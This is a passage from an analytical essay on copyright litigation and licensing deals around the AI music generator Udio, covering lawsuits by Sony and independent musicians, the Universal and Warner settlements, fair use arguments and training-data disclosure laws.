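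A legislature could also let anyone train on any recording for a set fee, which would pay musicians but give them no right to refuse. Dividing the money would be difficult. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, doubts that anyone can accurately trace a model's output back to particular training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*. If he is right, each musician's share would have to depend on a cruder measure, such as how often people stream the original recordings.

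Sony Music points out that since April 2024, Udio's terms of service have required anyone who uploads audio or lyrics to let Udio train on them. Sony takes this as proof that Udio knew it needed a licence for the labels' recordings too. That conclusion seems too strong, because companies routinely put broad permissions in their terms as a precaution. But the terms do show that Udio could ask for consent when doing so was easy and free.

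### Who is able to consent

Under copyright law, an AI company seeking permission to train on a recording would ask the copyright owner, which for most famous recordings is a record company. Sony Music says its companies own or exclusively control rights in well over a million recordings through their relationships with artists. Unless a performer's contract provides otherwise, the label can usually license a recording for training without the performer's agreement, and the performer can't license it if the label refuses.

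This makes one of Sony's arguments a little awkward. Sony accuses Udio of weakening artists' ability to decide whether a use of their work fits "their aesthetic and personal values". But a Sony artist who disliked a licence Sony had granted might have no more legal say than one whose recording Udio took from YouTube. Udio's planned licensed service is supposed to imitate only artists who opt in, but they would have that choice because of Udio's deals, not copyright law.

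In April 2024, Complete Music Update reported that the UK's Council of Music Makers had asked labels and publishers to get artists' and songwriters' consent before licensing music for AI training, and to disclose the terms. By January 2026, creators' groups in several countries were criticising the major labels for secrecy about their deals with Udio and others, according to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026). "Stealing Isn't Innovation" omits that complaint, which is unsurprising because its coalition includes the labels.

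Performers have some rights that don't depend on owning a recording. Many US states let people control the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice, and Tennessee strengthened its protection in 2024 with the ELVIS Act. Jason Isbell and other musicians have brought a proposed class action accusing Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Such a claim could let a signed artist object without the label's help. It would work better against outputs that sound recognisably like the artist than against training that leaves no audible trace.

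### Independent musicians in court

Independent musicians usually own their recordings but have nobody negotiating for them. Anthony Justice, a country singer and full-time truck driver from Tennessee, sued Udio in New York in June 2025. In *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Justice and his company, 5th Wheel Records, say that the major labels' lawsuit has left independent artists "without a seat at the table". They want to represent all independent artists who own recordings that have been available on any streaming service since the start of 2021, a group they put at thousands of people.

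Justice and his company call the decision to license songs to an AI company "a deeply personal one". They add that refusing later would not help, because artists cannot take back what a model has already learned. Udio denies that its models store copies, but this objection applies whether or not they do, since removing one song's influence from a trained model may require training it again.

Justice's evidence that Udio copied his songs is weaker than Sony's. Udio admitted gathering recordings from publicly available sources, and he argues that his must have been among them because they were publicly available too. They may well have been, but their availability doesn't prove that Udio copied them. His complaint also relies heavily on the Copyright Office's report, which he presents as showing that Udio's use "violates copyright protections". The report's example of a music generator helps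 his case, but the Office declined to judge particular cases.

In May 2026, Hellerstein let Justice's circumvention claim continue, as in Sony's case, but dismissed his claim that Udio's outputs were derivative works, meaning new works based on his songs. He dismissed it because the complaint lacked specific allegations, and gave Justice 30 days to add some, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026). He also dismissed the claims under Tennessee law, holding that federal copyright law displaced them. In Justice's parallel case against Suno, a court let the copyright and circumvention claims proceed but not the Tennessee consumer protection claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026).

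David Woulard and nine others filed a second proposed class action in Illinois in October 2025. Complete Music Update reported that they added claims under the state's privacy and publicity laws. The case moved to New York in August 2026. Udio may try to have the Illinois claims dismissed on the same ground as Justice's, but a claim about someone's voice or identity is further from copyright than one about unfair competition.

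Zachary Bishop, an electronic musician from Iowa who performs as Zanther, makes the kind of specific allegation that Justice lacked. In August 2025 he gave Udio the prompt "Song in the style of Zanther". According to Boles, Bishop says about 30 seconds of the resulting track substantially reproduce the chorus of "Tidal Wave", a song he released in 2024. In June 2026 he tried three more prompts, each naming one of his songs, and alleges that one output contained a lead synthesiser line very like his own. He sued over four songs on 4 December 2026.

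If the resemblance is as close as Bishop says, this is better evidence than Newton-Rex's examples. Cover versions are unlikely to explain the resemblance, because probably few people have covered Zanther. Bishop also typed no lyrics that could have influenced the melody. But no court has yet compared the two tracks, and two synth-pop songs can have a lot in common by chance.

Unlike Sony, Bishop may also be able to sue over a copied melody, because independent musicians who write their own material often own the copyright in the song as well as the recording. He wants the court to order Udio to destroy its copies of his songs and, as far as necessary, any model parameters derived from them. That would come closer to restoring his right to refuse than damages would, and could cost Udio far more than the $600,000 maximum for infringing four songs.

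### Musicians who back Udio

Some musicians have backed Udio. The rappers will.i.am and Common and the producer Tay Keith invested in its first funding round, which raised $10 million. UnitedMasters, which distributes music for independent artists, also invested. Sanchez told Rolling Stone at the launch that musicians had guided the company from the start and would be able to make money from what they created with it (Rolling Stone India).

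Common later signed "Stealing Isn't Innovation" as well. The two positions are compatible if he objects to unlicensed training and not to AI music. By January 2026 Udio had licences from Universal and Warner, but it was still defending its earlier unlicensed training in court with the fair use argument that the campaign condemns.

The best-known song made with Udio is "BBL Drizzy", a soul parody about the rapper Drake. The comedian Willonius Hatcher wrote the words and used Udio to generate the music in April 2024, and the producer Metro Boomin then sampled it. Udio's supporters see the song as an example of how someone with a good joke but no band can make a hit. Sony Music cites its commercial success as evidence that Udio's output competes with human recordings. Both descriptions are fair, since a producer who samples an AI-generated soul track doesn't have to pay for an old soul record.

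Another serious argument is that a strict consent rule would help the wrong people. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that led Udio's funding round, told the Copyright Office in 2023 that generative models need an "almost unimaginably massive amount of content", much of it under copyright. If every owner had to agree, the companies best placed to build a music generator would be those that already own large catalogues or can afford to license them. Start-ups would struggle, and the major labels would gain considerable control over who may compete.

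Udio's history partly answers this, since a small company was able to sign Universal, Warner and several organisations representing independents. But it signed them after it had trained its models and the majors had sued. Each of these organisations could also license many works at once, whereas finding and paying thousands of individual musicians would be slow and expensive. A consent rule would let someone like Bishop refuse permission without requiring any company to offer him a deal.

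## The licensing settlements and whether they set a precedent

Universal and Warner wanted to "set a precedent for how AI companies pay for music", according to a Financial Times report quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Both settled with Udio within weeks. A settlement can't set a legal precedent, but Sony is already using these two as evidence against Udio, and other companies may copy their terms.

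### What the companies agreed

Universal and Udio announced their deal on 29 October 2025, in a press release reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Dominoes start to drop* (2025). The deal combines a "compensatory legal settlement" with licences for Universal's recordings and songs. The companies promised a new subscription service in 2026, with models "trained on authorized and licensed music". Until then, Udio would keep its existing product running as a closed platform, so users couldn't take their tracks out and release them elsewhere. It would also fingerprint and filter what they made. Udio told users in *A New Era of Music* that artists would set permissions for what people could create in their style.

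Warner's deal followed on 19 November, on similar terms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform* (2025). Users will be able to make remixes, covers and new songs using the voices of artists and the compositions of songwriters who opt in, and Udio is to credit and pay those artists and songwriters. Warner did not announce any payment for past copying, though it may well have received one.

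The public doesn't know how much Udio paid, how the labels will divide the money with artists, or which recordings the licences cover. The announcements also don't make clear what artists are opting into. An artist who declines might keep their recordings out of the training data altogether, or might only stop users from asking for their voice and style while the model still trains on their recordings under the label's licence.

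Udio has since signed more licences. Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, agreed in January 2026 to let Udio train on recordings from members that choose to participate, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio strikes AI licensing deal with Merlin*. The publisher Kobalt followed in April, and by May Udio had also signed Believe, a distributor. On 10 June the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) announced an agreement that its members could join from 15 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers strike AI licensing deals with Udio and KLAY*. In the Merlin and NMPA deals, the label or publisher decides whether to opt in, and the musician may have no say.

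The NMPA's agreement values songs and recordings equally for training. Complete Music Update's *NMPA unveils AI licensing deals with Udio and Klay with 50/50 split* (2026) points out that in streaming, recordings earn more than three times as much as songs. Many Universal and Warner recordings contain songs that other publishers own, so a licence from the label alone may not be enough to use those recordings.

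The new service was still in development in September 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). It will reportedly be a mobile app called Starstruck. Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* describes it as an app for ordinary fans that pays royalties to rights holders each time a fan creates something. Sony accuses Udio of ripping streams, and Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reports that Udio has bought copy protection for the tracks it streams itself.

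### How users and musicians reacted

Udio stopped downloads as soon as it announced the Universal deal, and many paying users vowed to cancel, as Newsday reports. One wrote that "Udio can never be trusted again". Udio then gave users 48 hours, starting on 3 November, to retrieve their old tracks, according to LexisNexis' *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads after Universal settlement*. The users' complaint was reasonable, because Udio's terms had allowed them to use their tracks commercially, and Udio took away the means of doing so under a contract they had no part in.

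Newton-Rex, who had tested Udio's output in 2024, called the deal "a huge win for Universal, and for the music industry as a whole". The Music Artists Coalition, a US group, was warier. In Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*, the coalition asks what share artists will get, what happens when a song's co-writers disagree about AI training, and whether Universal will pay settlement money to artists or set it against their unrecouped balances. These balances are advances that the label has yet to recover from an artist's royalties, so an artist with a large balance might receive no cash.

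In Music Creators North America's *MCNA demands greater protections in GenAI settlements and licensing agreements* (2025), songwriters' groups refuse to accept assurances about opt-in until they have seen the entire deal in writing.

Their caution looks more justified since June 2026, when 31 organisations published an open letter to labels and publishers. The organisations say that major companies have been writing to tell artists they will be opted in to AI uses by default, Music Business Worldwide reports. The letter does not link this practice specifically to Udio's licences. The labels' international trade body replied that its members were suing infringers and developing licences so that artists would be paid.

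The American Federation of Musicians, a union whose members include session players, sued Universal and Warner on 5 June over their deals with Udio and Suno. Its *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* relies on a "new use" clause in the union's collective agreement with the labels. When a label uses a recording for a purpose the agreement doesn't cover, the clause requires the label to pay the musicians who played on it and to tell the union which recording was used, who appeared on it and who received it. The union says the labels have done neither.

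Universal replies that the clause only converts rates that other union agreements already set, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. Warner accuses the union of using the lawsuit to gain leverage in contract negotiations. Judge Edgardo Ramos let both labels move to dismiss, and briefing is due to finish on 11 September.

### Why no court has to follow the deals

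Universal and Warner settled with Udio by contract, dropping their claims in return for what Udio promised them. No judge decided whether Udio had infringed any copyrights or whether its training was fair use. The contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so Sony can demand different terms or refuse to settle, and Judge Vargas need not defer to the settlements when she decides Sony's case.

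Even a fair use ruling by Vargas wouldn't bind other judges. Binding precedent would have to come from an appeal to the Second Circuit, and each settlement makes an appeal less likely by removing a party that could bring one. If Sony also settled, the independent musicians' suits would be the main remaining route to a ruling on Udio's training, and those plaintiffs have much less money.

### The licences as evidence of a market

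Sony Music argues that market harm, the fourth fair use factor, includes harm to the market for AI training licences, and that Udio has proved such a market exists by paying to take part in it. Sony says no rational company will pay for its recordings if Udio may take them for free.

Sony relies on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 Second Circuit decision. Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their own files when the company could have paid for the copies through a central licensing body. The court counted the lost fees as market harm. It limited this rule to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and reasoned that copying is less fair when there is a ready way to pay for it.

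The obvious objection to treating Sony's lost licensing fee as evidence against fair use is that the argument is circular. Sony is entitled to a fee only if Udio's copying needs permission, and fair use doesn't need permission, so the argument assumes that the copying is unfair. Almost any copier could have offered to pay, so if lost fees always counted, the fourth fair use factor would almost always favour the owner.

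The *Texaco* court recognised this problem and answered that the reasoning becomes viciously circular only if the availability of a licence decides the case by itself. That answer helps, but it leaves open how much weight a judge should give the lost fees.

Udio has a helpful precedent from the same court, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). A publisher had failed to agree on a fee with the owner of Grateful Dead concert posters, and printed small images of them in a history of the band anyway. The Second Circuit found the use transformative and refused to count the lost fee as market harm. It added that a publisher willing to pay for images can still rely on fair use instead. The Supreme Court had made a similar point in 1994, in a case about 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", when it said that someone may ask for permission simply to avoid a lawsuit.

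Both judges in the 2025 California cases rejected the licensing argument. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria held that lost fees for a transformative use don't count because including them would make the analysis circular. In *Bartz*, Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop but held that copyright law did not entitle authors to exploit it. The trial judge in *Ross* did count harm to a potential market for AI training data, but he had also found that Ross's use was not transformative, which makes the three decisions easier to reconcile.

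The Copyright Office's 2025 report says that unlicensed use should count against the developer under the fourth fair use factor where licences for training are available or likely to be feasible. If the obstacles to licensing some kinds of work prove insurmountable, there is no functioning market to harm, and the factor may favour fair use. The Office recommended letting the market develop without government intervention for now. If gaps remained, Congress could consider extended collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses a whole class of works and owners who object can opt out.

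This approach could put independent musicians at a disadvantage. Sony can point to a working market because large catalogues are easy to license. A musician whom no organisation represents finds it harder to show that anyone would have bought a licence, so might have a weaker claim for the same copying. Merlin's and Believe's deals reduce this difference but don't remove it.

Udio's licences also show less than Sony suggests. They allow more than training, since the new service is meant to offer covers and remixes of identifiable songs and imitations of named singers' voices. Udio would want permission for much of that even if a court held that training was fair use. It also signed the first two licences while the licensors were suing it.

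The AI company Klay is better evidence of a market, because it licensed major catalogues for training without first being sued. It had licences from all three majors, including Sony, by November 2025, and the NMPA's president, David Israelite, praised it for securing them before launching. But whether the lost fees count still depends mostly on the first factor. If Vargas finds a music generator only modestly transformative, as the Copyright Office does, the case will look more like *Texaco*. If she finds it highly transformative, *Bill Graham* will make Sony's licensing argument very hard to win.

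### Can Sony use settlements as evidence?

Federal Rule of Evidence 408 limits what Sony can do with the Universal and Warner deals. A party may not use a settlement to prove or disprove "the validity or amount of a disputed claim". The rule is meant to let people settle without their compromise being treated as an admission. A judge may still admit a settlement for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased.

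Sony could say it is using the deals for another purpose, to show that a market exists. Udio could answer that the market matters only because it bears on fair use, and therefore on whether Sony's claim is valid. Sony could also argue that the rule doesn't apply because these deals settled other companies' claims, although courts have often applied it to settlements with third parties over the same events. Judges in patent cases have sometimes admitted settlement licences as evidence of a reasonable royalty, but warily, because the threat of a trial affects the price.

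Rule 408 is less of an obstacle to using the later licences as evidence, because Merlin, Kobalt, Believe and the NMPA were not plaintiffs in the labels' suit. The rule covers their contracts only if those also settled a disputed claim. Sony could probably base its argument on those deals and Klay's even if Vargas excluded the two settlements.

### The deals as data governance

Data governance means the rules and records that decide which data a company may use for training, by whom and on what terms. The settlements provide some of this by giving Udio permission to use very large catalogues, paying the owners and controlling what happens to the output. Universal cared a good deal about controlling the output. In Billboard's *UMG’s Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026), Michael Nash says that without a closed platform, AI companies would use artists' work to make derivatives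 that compete with the artists on other services. He also thought it would be harder to persuade artists to opt in.

A closed platform is a serious answer to market dilution, since tracks that stay on Udio can't fill up Spotify or take a share of its royalties. The platform may not stay closed, though. Sanchez, Udio's chief executive, told Music Business Worldwide that there might be ways to move tracks off the platform in two to five years, if everyone involved was comfortable with it.

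The deals are much weaker on disclosure. The companies have not announced any duty to publish what Udio trains on, or to let an outsider check that it uses only licensed music. Universal and Warner may have private rights to inspect the data, but those would not help anyone else. The musicians' union's existing contract is more demanding, at least on paper, because it requires labels to identify each recording they license for a new use.

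The companies haven't announced any deletion either. They agreed that Udio would keep its existing product available during the transition, and Udio built that product with audio it took from YouTube. The musicians' union alleges, on information and belief, that the licences also cover past training and let Udio develop new systems from the old models. If so, calling Udio "licensed" would partly mean that the labels had forgiven the original copying.

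Universal and Warner can settle only claims over the copying of their own music, so their deals don't cover the permanent library of Sony's recordings that Sony accuses Udio of keeping. Udio must preserve those files while the lawsuits last, but a governance agreement could require it to deny its engineers access to them and build the new models without them. None of the announced terms requires this.

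The deals offer no terms to people outside them, including independent musicians without a participating label or distributor. Session players may in practice be excluded too, depending on the outcome of the union's case.

The deals could also encourage other start-ups to copy first and pay later. When Music Business Worldwide asked Sanchez why Udio hadn't obtained licences at the beginning, he said it had been important to show that the technology existed and had a viable market. A competitor could reasonably conclude that the labels would rather deal with a company that already has a product and users. The strength of that incentive depends on how much Udio paid, which is secret.

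### Suno's licensed models

Warner settled with Suno days after settling with Udio, but on different terms. Suno's users can still download their songs, according to Music In Africa's *AI music firms, major labels clash over ‘Walled Garden’ model*. Universal still insists on closed platforms, and in September 2026 it licensed the audio company ElevenLabs to build a remix service using music from participating artists (Universal Music Group, 2026). The labels seem to agree that AI companies should license their training data, but disagree on what users may do with the music they generate.

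*Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno will retire all its earlier models, as it agreed to do in its settlement with Warner. Nobody has announced a similar commitment for Udio. Suno released the replacement, v6, on 9 September 2026. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said the new models contain no Universal or Sony data and combine licensed music with data on users' preferences, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026).

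Universal and Sony sued anyway. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). This is an allegation, but in general a new model can learn from an old one without using the original recordings, by training on the old model's output or on records of which outputs users liked. Retiring a model therefore doesn't necessarily remove its influence, and Udio will face the same question when it launches its licensed service. A company that promises to train on "authorized and licensed music" would need to say whether its old models' output counts.

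### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the *Bartz* authors' claims that it had pirated nearly half a million works. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Because the case was a class action, the settlement needed a judge's approval, and authors could read its terms, object to them or leave the class. The lawyers published a searchable list of the books covered by the settlement.

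In these respects the *Bartz* settlement is better governance than Udio's deals. It included thousands of authors who could never have negotiated with Anthropic on their own, although it left out many books that were not registered for copyright in time. But it covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. It is also a poor guide to what such a licence would cost, because Alsup's ruling had left only the pirated library in dispute, so Anthropic was paying for how it got the books.

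That makes the $3,000 figure more relevant to Sony's claims about stream ripping and a permanent library of recordings. At that rate, the 30,117 recordings in Sony's second suit would cost Udio about $90 million, nine times what it raised in its first funding round.

### Disclosure required by law

Legislators can require disclosures that companies would not agree to in a contract. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers that offer generative AI to the state's residents to post a summary of their training data. The summary must include the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The law applies to systems released since 2022, so it should cover Udio's original models as well as the licensed ones.

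An honest summary from Udio would have to address both the YouTube audio that it admitted in April 2026 to using and the copyright status of its training data. Copyright is a delicate subject for Udio because it told the court it did not know whether Sony's recordings were protected. But the statute requires only a high-level summary, so Udio could comply without naming any songs.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The official template for the summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, so a completed summary would probably reveal a reliance on YouTube. But a model that only makes music may not count as general-purpose, because the Act defines these models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. As adopted, the Act gives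 developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

Neither law gives musicians the right to refuse or to be paid, and neither requires the title-by-title records that the songwriters' groups want. Bishop could read a complete California summary without learning whether Udio had trained on "Tidal Wave".
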